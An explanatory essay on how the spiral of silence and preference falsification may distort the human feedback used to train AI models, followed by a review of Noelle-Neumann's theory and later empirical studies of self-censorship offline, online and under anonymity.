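# Spiral of silence and preference falsification in feedback used to train AI

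## How human opinions reach an AI model

The German public-opinion researcher Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described a spiral of silence, in which people who feel outnumbered stop voicing their view, which makes it look rarer than it is and leads more of them to stop. The economist Timur Kuran used the term preference falsification for misrepresenting one's preferences under perceived social pressure. Both were writing about human societies, but their ideas bear on artificial intelligence because developers build chatbots from what people have written and then adjust them according to what people appear to prefer.

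*The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reprints Varsha Bansal's investigation for the Guardian. One rater, who checked Google's AI products for the contractor GlobalLogic, told Bansal that she read a prompt and two sample responses, chose the response that better fitted the guidelines, and marked any violations. Other raters then judged the same case. If their ratings differed, the raters held a "consensus meeting", and in practice, she said, "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". A rater who gave way might well have still thought the original answer was right, even though the changed answer was the one recorded.

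This is one anonymous worker's account, and Bansal's article does not compare ratings from before and after such meetings. Some raters may have changed their ratings because a colleague persuaded them. Google told the Guardian that these ratings are one of many aggregated data points it uses to measure its systems, and that they do not directly affect its algorithms or models. Even if that is true, an insincere rating could mislead the people who decide whether a product has improved.

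A rater's private opinion is what she thinks when nobody else's reaction is at stake, and her expressed opinion is what she says, writes or clicks where somebody might react. The two usually agree. When they differ, the effect on the record depends on whether she stays silent or claims the opposite view. Suppose six out of ten people favour a proposal. If three of the six say nothing, three of the seven recorded opinions are favourable, so the expressed share (the fraction of recorded opinions that support a view) is 43%. If those three instead claim to oppose the proposal, all ten opinions are on record and the expressed share drops to 30%. In both cases a majority looks like a minority, and a developer who has only the records cannot tell that this has happened.

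### Three channels

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026), a disclosure for the European market, puts the text at more than ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Much of it comes from the open web, through the public archive Common Crawl and Anthropic's own crawler. Anybody can read these pages, including the writer's employer, relatives and neighbours, who can punish the writer for an unpopular post. A pseudonym reduces that risk but does not always remove it. The developer filters the collected text and removes duplicates, but has no record of posts that people decided not to publish.

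Anthropic's web crawler does not access pages that require a password or sign-in, according to the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This excludes many closed groups where people may speak more freely. Datasets that Anthropic licenses or obtains privately could fill some of the gap, but the company says only that the private ones cover diverse domains and content types.

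Paid raters supply far less text but influence the finished model's behaviour much more directly. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, the journalist Cox (2026) describes a project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and criticises a set of candidate replies. The public never sees these judgments, but the people who do have power over the rater's job. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI's projects also employ contractors to review other contractors' work, and that firms remove people whom they catch using AI to do their work. That rule concerns raters' methods, not their opinions, but a rater inclined to give an unusual answer still knows that somebody may check it. How much a rater risks by dissenting will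 depend on how the firm selects, pays and dismisses its raters. The developer keeps each judgment as a choice or a score, sometimes with a written comment.

Ordinary users also contribute, through their conversations and the buttons beside a reply. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows the usual designs, which are a thumbs up or down and a choice between two replies shown side by side. The contractors were reading users' prompts, even though a user in this setting seems to have no audience. Some of the prompts that Cox saw asked ChatGPT to keep the contents to itself. The contractors' dashboard left out the username but sometimes included a summary of the user's past activity and, in some cases, where the user might live. OpenAI filters out personal information beforehand and acknowledges that the filter can miss some.

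So the main risk to users is that an identifying detail slips through and exposes them, which can affect what they type only if they know about it. When someone presses a thumb button in Claude, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* (2026).

### From ratings to a reward model

Most of the concern about hidden preferences centres on reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out its simplest form in four steps:

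1. Raters rank different replies from the model by some criterion, such as which is less harmful.
2. Where several raters have ranked the same replies, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority.
3. The developer uses the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which can then score any reply, including replies that no rater has seen.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the original model so that replies with high scores become more likely.

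The raters' part ends at the second step. After that, the reward model scores replies in their place, and it scores far more than they could read. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the raters' recorded choices.

To turn comparisons into scores, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

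P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here a and b are two replies to the same prompt, and P(a preferred to b) is the probability that a rater picks a. The reward model gives the replies scores r(a) and r(b). The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts the difference between the scores into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for a gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%.

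Training uses the formula in reverse, looking for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), summed over all the comparisons. The sum takes into account only which response was chosen and which was rejected. In Anthropic's early work, raters marked how strong their preference was on an eight-point scale, but, as Lambert notes, the developers reduced each answer to a binary signal before training the reward model. A rater who barely leaned towards b, perhaps under some pressure, counted as much as one who was sure.

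The formula has no term for a gap between the recorded choice and the private preference. Suppose the ten people from the earlier example are raters comparing two replies, and six privately prefer a. If everyone answers honestly, the best-fitting lead for a is ln(6/4), or about 0.41. If three of the six record b instead, the count is three to seven and the lead becomes ln(3/7), about −0.85. If those three skip the comparison, the count is three to four and the lead is ln(3/4), about −0.29. Either way, the reward model scores b higher, and training pushes the chatbot towards the reply that most raters liked less.

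Fewer than half of the majority need to misreport their preference to reverse the recorded result. Let p be the share of raters who privately prefer a to b, and q the fraction of them who record b. If nobody misreports in the other direction, the expressed share for a is p(1 − q), which falls below one half once q exceeds 1 − 1/(2p). With a 60% majority, that happens when slightly more than one in six of its members record b. Hiring more raters under the same pressure only makes the wrong estimate more precise. A reward model learns from many prompts at once, so scattered misreports may partly cancel out. But misreports caused by social pressure are unlikely to be scattered, because it tends to push many people the same way on the same topics.

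Without singling out social pressure, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that RLHF assumes responses reflect genuine preferences when often they do not. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls anything that affects the feedback but is absent from the preference model's training data "hidden context". A domineering colleague in a consensus meeting would seem to fit that definition. The paper also proves that standard preference learning combines the preferences of raters with differing values according to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many alternatives it beats. Like other voting rules, it gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences to pull the model their way.

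Strategic misreporting and sabotage are not preference falsification in Kuran's sense. A rater who misreports strategically wants influence and may not fear anyone's disapproval. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they sometimes chose at random and sometimes picked the worst reply on purpose. These motives can produce the same recorded choice as fear of disapproval, so a mismatch between a rater's recorded choice and actual preference does not by itself show that the rater felt pressure to conform.

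A developer may not have asked for the rater's own opinion. Coyne distinguishes pipelines by whether raters extend the designers' judgment to new cases, supply independent evidence, or have some authority of their own as representatives of the public. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to their own preferences, so a rater on that project who set aside a personal view and applied the instructions was doing the job properly. Anthropic's early raters, by contrast, were free to interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and a rater who hid a personal reading would have withheld what the researchers wanted. Coyne adds that many instructions leave raters unsure which role they have, and then it is hard to say whether a given answer is false.

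### What human ratings still decide

Human ratings are a smaller part of training than they were in the first years of RLHF. When a computer can check an answer, developers can reward the model for passing the check, and nobody has to rate the individual reply. For example, code can test whether a program compiles, whether a mathematical answer is correct, or whether a reply is all in lower case.

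Other comparisons now come from a language model, which ranks the replies in place of a person and is much cheaper. In constitutional AI, the model applies written principles that people have chosen. Human opinion still influences the rankings because, as Coyne observes, the judging model learns what a word such as "harmful" means from its pretraining text. If people kept certain views out of public text, the judging model has had less chance to learn them.

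Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. European law now requires summaries of training content, but these are of limited help. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by the Irish research group AIAL, reports that many have not appeared and that the rest are very difficult to find.

AI companies still use human judgment. Anthropic's system card of September 2026 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers, and the contractors on Project Lily were training ChatGPT to be suitably warm and less sycophantic (less prone to flattery and easy agreement). For professional work that has no objective test, such as financial analysis or advertising copy, AI companies have spent billions of dollars on experts who write detailed grading criteria. The Chinese report *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*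 ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) describes people who write ideal answers to sample questions and then list what makes them ideal. An expert's judgment may then apply to thousands of replies that the expert never reads.

People have little reason to lie about whether a program runs, but they have more reason to be guarded about religion, politics, or whether a joke is offensive, and there is no automatic check for those subjects. Automation has therefore replaced human ratings mainly where falsification was least likely, so the average remaining rating is probably at greater risk of being falsified than the average rating was before.

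Whether the risk is real depends on whether the posts, ratings and conversations that developers collect contain enough falsified preferences to matter, and whether training on them increases conformity by producing a chatbot that repeats the approved view and so makes dissent look rarer than it is. One could be true without the other. Raters might often falsify their preferences on matters that hardly affect what a chatbot tells anyone, and a chatbot trained on honest ratings could still encourage conformity if it gave every user the majority's opinion.

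## The spiral of silence: Noelle-Neumann's theory

Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann directed the Allensbach Institute, a West German polling organisation, and her theory grew out of a puzzle in its surveys before the federal election of September 1965. As she recalled in *Pesquisa eleitoral e clima de opinião* ("Election research and the climate of opinion"; 1993), the institute had asked people how they meant to vote and who they thought would win. In December 1964 neither the Christian Democrats nor the Social Democrats led on either question. Voting intentions stayed close until the following August, while the share of people expecting a Christian Democratic victory rose above 50% and the share expecting a Social Democratic one fell to 16%. Voting intentions moved the same way only towards the end, and the Christian Democrats won by more than eight percentage points.

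Noelle-Neumann took more than six years to arrive at an explanation. She supposed that Christian Democrats had been more willing to show their allegiance, through badges, stickers and arguments, which made their party look stronger than it was. Social Democrats then grew quieter, and wavering voters eventually moved to the side that looked stronger. She could not establish why the Christian Democrats had been more confident, but she suggested that the Queen's visit to Germany that summer, when the Christian Democratic chancellor shared the attention, might have helped.

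She looked for the pattern deliberately in the early election of 1972. Support for the two parties again stayed level for months while expectations of who would win shifted, this time towards the Social Democrats. Now the Christian Democrats took off their badges and did not react when people defaced their posters. The Social Democrats gained about three points in a last-minute swing and won. Since the parties had swapped roles, she concluded that the reaction was a general human one rather than specific to one party's voters.

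Expectations moved first in both elections, but that does not show that they caused the votes. Shortly before the 1965 election, Time reported that each party had 45% of the decided voters and that one voter in four was undecided. People who expected a Christian Democratic victory may have guessed correctly how the undecided would vote. The ballot was also secret, so Social Democrats who had stopped voicing their views could still vote for their party. The theory explains the results only if some people changed their votes as well as their public behaviour.

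### The chain of premises

Noelle-Neumann's *The Spiral of Silence*, an article of 1974, sets out the theory, which she later expanded into a book with the same title. The book's second edition, *The Spiral of Silence* (1993), adds a reply to her critics. The argument has five steps:

1. Society threatens people who deviate from accepted opinion with isolation, for example by mocking or avoiding them.
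2. Most people fear isolation.
3. They therefore keep watch on which opinions are common and which are gaining ground. Noelle-Neumann called this ability a quasi-statistical sense, and what it picks up is the climate of opinion.
4. People who think their view is dominant or gaining ground speak freely, and people who think it is losing ground tend to keep quiet.
5. This speech and silence change the climate that everyone else perceives. The louder side looks bigger than it is, so more of its opponents fall silent.

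Wolfgang Donsbach, Noelle-Neumann's former colleague at Mainz, acknowledged that nobody had tested all the theory's steps at once. In *The challenge of the spiral-of-silence theory*, he doubted that anyone could, given the limits of time and method. The theory therefore depends on separate evidence for each step.

The claim that dissenters are threatened with isolation needs evidence that people punish them, or at least that dissenters expect it. Noelle-Neumann measured the expectation by having interviewers show people a picture of a car with a slashed tyre and an illegible party sticker, and ask which party the sticker was probably for. She also compared the votes that people said they had cast with the official result. If fewer people admitted to voting for a party than had done so, she inferred that its supporters were under pressure. The official result gives this measure a known correct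 total, although faulty memory could also produce a gap. The measure also implies that some people misstate their preferences to interviewers, which is a problem for her because most of her evidence comes from interviews.

Noelle-Neumann relied on laboratory work by the psychologist Solomon Asch as evidence for the fear of isolation, and described it in a lecture, *Macht und Einfluß der Medien* ("Power and influence of the media"). Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after his assistants had all given the same wrong answer. Of every ten subjects, two never went along with the wrong answer, two did so once or twice, and six did so more often.

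The lecture also describes an experiment closer to her own subject. In 1952 Harold Kelley and Edmund Volkart had 145 Boy Scouts listen to a speech attacking scouting's traditional values. Half the boys then filled in a questionnaire they believed was anonymous, while the other half expected to defend their answers in front of the group. The boys who expected an audience departed from scouting values much less often. The experiment shows that expecting an audience changes what people say they believe, but it doesn't show that fear was the reason.

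Testing for the quasi-statistical sense requires comparing what people think others believe with what others actually believe. In January 1971 the institute asked about recognising East Germany, when supporters and opponents were about equal in number. Some 49% of supporters thought most West Germans were for recognition, and 57% of opponents thought most were against it. Critics call this the looking-glass effect, in which people project their own opinion onto everyone else. There was less projection when the institute asked about the future. While 70% of supporters expected their side to grow over the next year, only 29% of opponents expected theirs to.

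Donsbach replies to the critics that when the perceived climate changes, it changes in the same direction among supporters of different parties, which projection alone would not explain. People may be better at noticing movement in opinion than at judging its size. In *La espiral del silencio*, Noelle-Neumann reported that a real shift of two or three per cent in an important attitude can appear as a shift of ten or fifteen per cent in what people think others believe.

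### The train test

To find out who would speak, Noelle-Neumann asked people to imagine a long train journey on which other passengers were discussing a controversial subject. In a later version, the journey lasts five hours, somebody in the compartment starts to speak very unfavourably about a political party, and respondents say whether they would like to talk to this person. Where long train journeys are unusual, the conversation takes place during a rest stop on a bus trip. The passengers are strangers because the theory is about the judgment of an anonymous public. Respondents give their own opinion at another point in the interview, so the researcher can compare how willing each camp is to talk.

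One comparison from August 1972 looked at people who expected socialism to establish itself in West Germany. Of the 229 who welcomed this, 53% wanted to discuss it, compared with 28% of the 388 who saw it as a danger. The worried group therefore made up 63% of these respondents but only about 47% of those willing to talk, so anyone listening to the discussion would have thought they were a slight minority.

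This result is weaker evidence of fear than it seems, because it compares a winning camp with a losing one and does not show whether the individuals who kept quiet felt outnumbered. Critics made this point, and Donsbach conceded that Noelle-Neumann's data did not measure this feeling, the only thing that could produce the fear. In *Determinanten oeffentlicher Kommunikationsbereitschaft*, Fuchs (1991) tested this directly in a German survey and found that readiness to speak was unrelated to whether people thought they were in the majority.

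The train test also requires people to predict their own behaviour, which they may do badly. Noelle-Neumann avoided this problem in another question by asking respondents whether anyone had recently tried to persuade them to vote for a particular party. She could then compare the answers with each party's support to estimate which parties' supporters were actually talking.

### When a spiral should occur

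Noelle-Neumann expected a spiral of silence only on issues that meet three conditions. The issue must divide people, since otherwise there is no losing side to fall silent. Opinion on it must be changing, because where norms are settled people already know what they can safely say. It must also have a moral dimension, so that people who hold the wrong view seem bad, not merely mistaken, and risk isolation.

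A spiral of silence also requires the mass media to take an identifiable position. People learn about the climate of opinion beyond their immediate surroundings mostly from the media, and Noelle-Neumann thought television was especially powerful. A newspaper reader can skip an article, but West German viewers at the time usually had three channels and had to sit through a whole programme to see the part they wanted. The media also supply one side with ready-made arguments, which makes its view easier to express. So the side that appears to be winning can silence the other even if it isn't the majority.

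Noelle-Neumann said that tests of her theory meant little unless they took account of what the media were saying. Yet, as Donsbach notes, she often published results without analysing any media content. She believed she could infer from surveys which side the media had favoured. If most people misjudged which opinion was the majority's (pluralistic ignorance), and the minority was more outspoken, she reasoned that the media had probably favoured the minority. That inference is circular if a researcher then uses the same survey as evidence of the media's influence.

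Two of the twelve topics in Noelle-Neumann's early surveys did not fit the basic prediction. Opponents of West Germany's treaties with Moscow and Warsaw, and supporters of the conservative politician Franz Josef Strauss, were minorities of 17% to 25%, but they were at least as willing to speak as the majority. She suggested that a long struggle can reduce a losing side to a hard core who state their view whatever the climate of opinion. Some of them get used to isolation, and many seek out people and media that agree with them. She later added an avant-garde of artists, intellectuals and reformers, who put up with isolation because they believe they are ahead of their time.

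Both groups are plausible, and Noelle-Neumann needed somebody like them to explain how an unpopular opinion ever becomes popular. But the French psychologist Serge Moscovici thought she had added them as an afterthought where the main theory failed, according to *Spiral of Silence*, a textbook chapter by the communication scholar Em Griffin. To answer him, a researcher would have to identify the hard core before measuring who speaks, perhaps by showing that their side had once been larger and that its more timid members had gone quiet. If the idea of a hard core is right, the dissent that remains on record comes disproportionately from the most stubborn dissenters and may be a poor guide to what the silent ones think.

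### Silence at one moment and silence that grows

The theory makes a static claim, that people who feel outnumbered speak less than people who feel they are in the majority, and a dynamic claim, that this silence makes them look even more outnumbered, which leads to more silence. Only the dynamic claim describes a spiral, but Thurre, Gale and Staerklé (2019) point out in *Speaking up or Silencing out in the Face of Rising Right-Wing Populism* that most research has tested the static claim.

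The static claim can be true without any spiral. Suppose a population is evenly split, and 40% of each camp speaks when the two sides look equal. By chance, one camp's share of expressed opinion falls to 45%, five points below half. If each point below half lowers that camp's willingness to speak by 0.4 percentage points and raises the other camp's by the same amount, 38% of the first camp and 42% of the other will speak next. The first camp's expressed share is then 38/80, or 47.5%. The camp that looks smaller is speaking less, but its distance from half has halved and will halve again in the next round.

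Now suppose each missing point changes willingness by 1.2 percentage points. The figures become 34% and 46%, and the expressed share falls to 42.5%, then to about 39%, then to 33%, although nobody has changed their mind. In general, if d is the distance of the expressed share from one half, c is the willingness to speak when the sides look equal, and s is the change in willingness per point of distance,

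d(next) = (s / 2c) × d(now)

The static claim requires only that s be greater than zero, while a spiral requires s to be greater than 2c, which is 0.8 in this example. If people magnify small differences about fivefold, as Noelle-Neumann's figures on perceived shifts might suggest, the threshold drops to 0.16. A weak effect on each person can therefore still produce a spiral, but only if people misjudge the climate of opinion badly enough.

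A one-time survey can also miss a spiral that has not started or has already ended. Thurre and colleagues cite a review in which 28 of 32 studies had ignored the timing or got it wrong. A proper test would follow both camps over time and see whether the difference in their outspokenness widens. Neither part of Noelle-Neumann's own evidence quite meets this standard. Her election surveys cover many months, but she thought of the explanation only after 1965, so that year's surveys could not have been designed to test it. The socialism result measures willingness to speak, but only once.

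If the static claim holds for raters, that alone would distort the feedback used to train AI. For a spiral to develop, raters would also have to learn, directly or indirectly, what other raters have said.

### Fear, friends and indifference

Noelle-Neumann rarely checked whether silent people were more afraid of isolation than talkative ones. Griffin suggests that silent people may be shy, or may not want to embarrass somebody who disagrees. Other critics argue that people conform because they like a group and identify with it, or because they have weighed the pros and cons. Donsbach replies that the theory never claimed fear was the only cause. That is a reasonable defence, but it makes the theory harder to refute and leaves open how much of the silence fear explains. This matters in practice because anonymity should help people speak up if they fear a reaction, but do little for those who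 are simply reserved.

The opinions of friends, relatives and colleagues may also matter more than national opinion. Asch's subjects could resist the group when just one other person agreed with them, so a few like-minded friends might protect someone from a hostile public. Donsbach replies that friends are also exposed to the media and the general climate of opinion, so they may partly be passing on that climate's influence. But he also reports a Dutch study in which people on the quieter side of an issue were even quieter if their friends disagreed with them.

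Eilders, Gerads and colleagues (2022), in *Family, friends and taxi drivers in hybrid networks*, object that Noelle-Neumann took the media's dominance for granted, though it is an empirical question. Their revised model separates the sources from which people learn about opinion, the groups whose opinion they perceive, and the audience in front of them. Someone might learn from television that the country agrees with her and still say nothing at a family dinner. Likewise, raters in GlobalLogic's consensus meetings had to deal first with the colleague in front of them, whatever the public thought.

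Finally, people may be silent because they do not care. Noelle-Neumann could check this because she had divided the respondents to her socialism question by their interest in politics. Among interested people, 67% of those who welcomed socialism wanted to talk, against 43% of those who feared it. Among the rest, the figures were 34% and 16%. The losing side was quieter in both groups, so lack of interest cannot explain the whole difference. Interest still mattered more, making a difference of 27 to 33 points, compared with 18 to 24 for being on the winning side.

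But pressure may affect how interested people are. Paul Lazarsfeld's study of the 1940 American presidential election found that voters with conflicting loyalties tended to escape the conflict by losing interest in the election. If people on a losing side do the same, some who seem indifferent lost interest under pressure, and a comparison that holds interest constant will understate how many people the climate of opinion has silenced.

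## How strong the spiral of silence is, offline, online and under anonymity

People who feel outnumbered speak up less on average, but usually only a little. Carroll Glynn, Andrew Hayes and James Shanahan found this in a 1997 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier research) of 17 studies. They published another ten years later, and Thurre and colleagues describe the effects in both as small but statistically significant. In *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited*, Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski (2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants. They found a correlation of 0.10 between the climate of opinion people perceived and whether they expressed their own. No later meta-analysis seems to have replaced theirs.

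In a group of 200 people where half feel outnumbered and 100 speak, a correlation of 0.10 means that about 45 of the speakers come from the outnumbered half and 55 from the other. With no correlation, 50 would come from each half. At 0.10, the perceived climate of opinion accounts for about 1% of the variation in who speaks.

The correlation was much larger, at 0.34, when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about "obtrusive" issues, meaning ones they encounter in their own lives, such as rising prices. In the same imaginary group, 33 of the speakers would come from the outnumbered half and 67 from the other. This supports the critics who thought that friends and relatives matter more than national opinion. But it is the largest of several subgroup results, so its size may be partly due to luck.

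The correlation was no weaker online than offline, and it did not depend on how many people were listening, how researchers designed their studies or how they measured expression. Pew Research Center's *Social Media and the ‘Spiral of Silence’*, a survey about Edward Snowden's disclosures of American surveillance, also found that people were more willing to share their views, both online and offline, if they thought their audience agreed. Thurre and colleagues suspect that effects look small because researchers usually ask what people would do in a hypothetical situation rather than what they have done. But if that were the main reason, the correlation should have varied with how researchers measured expression.

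An effect of this size is probably too weak to produce a spiral unless people misjudge the climate of opinion. Suppose the outnumbered half think 35% of the public agrees with them, and the other half think 65% does. Willingness to speak then rises by ten points as perceived support rises by thirty, or a third of a point per point. If half of each camp speaks when opinion is evenly split, a spiral requires willingness to rise by more than one point for each point of perceived support. Silence would fade from round to round unless people magnified small differences in opinion more than threefold, which Noelle-Neumann's figures suggest they sometimes do.

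### Whether the silence grows

Matthes (2015), in *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence*, surveyed the same people three times about unemployment to test whether those who saw opinion turn against them also became quieter. He used a latent growth model, which estimates a starting level and a rate of change for each person, and found that they did, as the theory predicts. This is better evidence than a single survey can provide, but it covers only one issue, and the two changes may have a common cause.

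Thurre and colleagues looked for the same process in whole countries. They used surveys of 195,194 people in 15 European countries between 2002 and 2016, and measured activity by whether people had signed a petition, displayed a campaign badge or sticker, or joined a lawful demonstration in the past year. In seven countries, the gap in activity between supporters and opponents of immigration changed over time. Supporters became less active relative to opponents in France, Ireland and Switzerland, and more active relative to them in Germany, Hungary, Poland and the United Kingdom. Supporters were more active than opponents in all 15 countries, so a single survey would not have revealed these changes.

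But only in Germany did one camp become more active while the other became less active, which is the pattern the theory describes. In the other six countries, the gap changed mainly because one side's activity changed. The researchers had not predicted which side would fall silent, so they counted a shift in either direction as a spiral. They also could not tell what people had petitioned or demonstrated about. The study shows that the gap in outspokenness between two camps can grow over many years, but it provides only weak evidence that perceived opinion was the cause.

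### Twelve communities on Reddit

Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2026), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, studied political discussion on Reddit, where accounts are not directly linked to people's offline identities. They looked at subreddits, which are communities with their own rules and moderators. The researchers could not find unspoken opinions by reading posts, so they had a language model propose controversial topics with two opposing views on each. Members of two large subreddits then checked that the topics belonged there.

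The main survey covered eleven topics, including abortion, affirmative action and military spending. The researchers recruited American adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and quizzed them to confirm that they knew the subreddits they claimed to use. Participants chose the view they agreed with and estimated how far most members of the subreddit shared it. They then imagined a discussion in which nobody had yet expressed that view, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to post it from their main account. After exclusions, the researchers had 439 responses from 58 people in twelve subreddits.

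Participants felt outnumbered in about a quarter of the responses, including cases where they thought most members were neutral. In 72.1% of these cases they were counted as silent, meaning that they rated their likelihood of posting at 4, the neutral midpoint, or lower. They were likely to post in the other 27.9%. For people who felt they were in the majority, the paper gives the share likely to post as 47.2% in one place and 52.8% in another. These add up to 100%, so one of them is probably the share who were unlikely to post.

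On average across the topics, people were about twice as likely to share a view they thought was popular as one they thought was not. On affirmative action, they were four times as likely. On the ethics of drone warfare, the outnumbered side was slightly more willing to speak than the majority.

The average rating was 4.15 among people who felt they were in the majority and 3.01 among those who did not, a gap of 1.14 points. The gap fell to 0.76 once the researchers accounted for factors such as how strongly people held the view and how often they usually posted.

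Participants were also less willing to upvote a comment that expressed their own view if they thought the view was unpopular. They were likely to upvote 65.4% of these comments, compared with 83.0% when they thought the view was popular. After the same adjustments, the gap was only 0.22 points, which could have arisen by chance (p = 0.07), and the researchers had not planned this analysis. Some people may also treat an upvote as a judgment that a comment is worth the community's attention. Even so, participants would have upvoted 53.3% of the unpopular views they were unwilling to post, so counting votes would recover some opinions that collecting comments misses.

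Outnumbered people were more willing to comment in subreddits they considered diverse, and less willing where moderators removed more posts (removal rates ranged from 16.0% to 41.5%). Neither link was statistically significant when the researchers used a model better suited to ratings on a seven-point scale (p = 0.11 for both). They had expected moderation to make people feel safer, and suggest that members may instead fear having their own comments removed. But when they replaced removal rates with the number of subscribers per moderator, outnumbered people were less willing to comment where moderators were scarcer. It is hard to see why both more removals and fewer moderators would silence people, and either measure may reflect something else, such as community size.

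The finding about diversity also needs careful interpretation, because a diverse community may or may not be hostile. Chen (2018) found that more disagreement in a person's social media network promoted the spiral of silence, as did more publicness. Perhaps people speak more freely when they see no single majority, but hold back when they expect the people around them to object.

The same paper compares what people post on r/politics with what its members believe. In a survey of 218 active members, 58.6% described themselves as liberal. The researchers also took 50,000 posts from 2022 and 2023 that linked to news articles, and classified the outlets using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Of the links they could classify, 74.4% went to liberal-leaning outlets. A gap that size would arise if liberal members posted about twice as many links per person as everyone else.

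That matches the ratio in the survey, but it may be a coincidence. The ratings covered only 59.1% of the links, a few very active members could have posted a large share of them, and people sometimes share articles from outlets they disagree with. The comparison shows that the content was more liberal than the surveyed members, which matters to anyone who treats forum text as a sample of opinion. It doesn't show that the others were afraid to post.

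### How a high silence rate fits with a small correlation

The 72.1% silence rate includes people who would have kept quiet even if they hadn't felt outnumbered, so it makes the effect look much larger than a correlation of 0.10 does. On Reddit, about half of those who thought most members agreed with them were also unlikely to post. Feeling outnumbered could therefore account for at most 19 to 25 of the 72 percentage points, depending on which of the two majority figures is right.

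A correlation depends only on the difference between the groups. The Reddit percentages imply a correlation of about 0.2 between feeling outnumbered and staying silent, before any adjustment, which is higher than the average in the meta-analysis. However, the researchers deliberately chose controversial subjects.

Willingness to comment also depends heavily on individual habits. Some people comment on almost anything and others on almost nothing, whatever they think the majority believes. In Zhao and colleagues' study, measured participant characteristics, such as how often people posted, explained 21.9% of the variation in willingness to comment. Adding whether people felt outnumbered, along with measures of the community, raised this to 24.4%. Also accounting for which participant and which subreddit each response came from raised it to 81%.

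Surveys that ask people whether they feel free to speak have a similar problem. *Self-censorship and the spiral of silence*, an article from Middle Tennessee State University, reports a survey in which the number of Americans who felt unable to speak their minds was roughly three to four times as high as in the McCarthy era, the anti-communist campaign of the early 1950s. This rise is compatible with a small correlation between feeling outnumbered and staying silent. If people who feel they are in the majority have become as cautious as those who feel outnumbered, many more people will say they hold back, but the gap between the two groups will be no larger.

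### Why a survey cannot show that fear is the cause

The Reddit participants reported their perceptions and intentions at the same time, and the researchers say they cannot draw causal conclusions. People who feel outnumbered may stay silent because they expect a tedious argument or think one comment will change nothing. Causation could also run the other way, because people who never mention an opinion seldom hear from others who share it and may conclude that few do. The survey did not ask whether participants feared isolation. It did include a personality scale measuring their general willingness to censor themselves, but this did not significantly predict who would comment.

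A better test randomly assigns people to a friendly or hostile climate, as Gearhart and Zhang (2014) did with 760 people who imagined a social media discussion about the bullying of gay people. Participants' reactions depended on their general willingness to censor themselves and, to some extent, on whether they agreed with what they took to be national opinion. The experiment did not randomize either factor, so both findings are correlations. Participants who thought the issue was important were more willing to speak, which may help explain why feeling outnumbered does not silence everyone.

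### Anonymity in fact and anonymity as people perceive it

If fear of other people's reactions causes the silence, hiding a speaker's identity should reduce it. Technical anonymity depends on what others can find out, for example whether a system stores a name with an answer. Perceived anonymity is how unidentifiable people believe they are. The two can differ, since someone may write freely under a pseudonym that is easy to trace, or be cautious in a survey that really is anonymous. Of the two, only perceived anonymity can affect what a person decides to say, but technical anonymity determines whether anyone can punish them for it afterwards.

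Ho and McLeod (2008), in *Social-Psychological Influences on Opinion Expression in Face-to-Face and Computer-Mediated Communication*, randomly assigned 352 American students to imagine discussing same-sex marriage either face to face or in an online chat room. Students who were more afraid of isolation were less willing to speak, but this fear made less difference in the chat room. The experiment supports the idea that fear matters, but anonymity may not be why it mattered less in the chat room, which also removes tone of voice and facial expressions. In addition, four of the six questions measuring fear of isolation were about enjoying, valuing or avoiding arguments, so students who simply disliked arguing would have scored as fearful.

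Technical anonymity does not seem to remove the effect completely. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by Gi Woong Yun and Sung-Yeon Park in which people were reluctant to share views they thought were unpopular even in a completely anonymous online forum. The upvotes, which other members cannot trace to a voter, also suggest this, though less clearly. Perhaps people carry habits from public life into private settings, or don't fully believe they are anonymous. Some may see little point in supporting a losing side, in which case anonymity would make no difference.

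Most of the evidence on perceived anonymity comes from comparisons between platforms. Oz, Shahin and Greeves (2024), in *Platform affordances and spiral of silence*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans about expressing opinions on systemic racism. Fear of isolation had a significant effect on Facebook, where people tend to connect with those they know, but not on Twitter, where they connect more over shared interests. On Twitter, people who felt more anonymous were more willing to speak. *Perceived Social Sanctions and Deindividuation*, a survey of 535 people, found that the link between expected punishment and willingness to speak depended on deindividuation, the feeling of being less identifiable as an individual. Users felt this more on Twitter than on Facebook. These differences may partly reflect who uses each platform, since people who like to argue with strangers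 may prefer Twitter.

In *It's Going to be Out There For a Long Time*, a preregistered experiment with 772 people, participants were less willing to express a political opinion on three of four topics when the message would stay online. The effect was small to medium. Willingness to speak was not associated with agreement with the perceived climate of opinion. People seemed instead to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of speaking, and the permanence of a message changed that calculation.

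This result is a problem for the theory because the researchers had committed to their predictions in advance. One experiment does not overturn the average of 66 studies, and with a true correlation of only 0.10, some studies will find no effect. But the experiment suggests that people consider who might read a message years later, when opinion may have changed, as well as what the majority thinks today.

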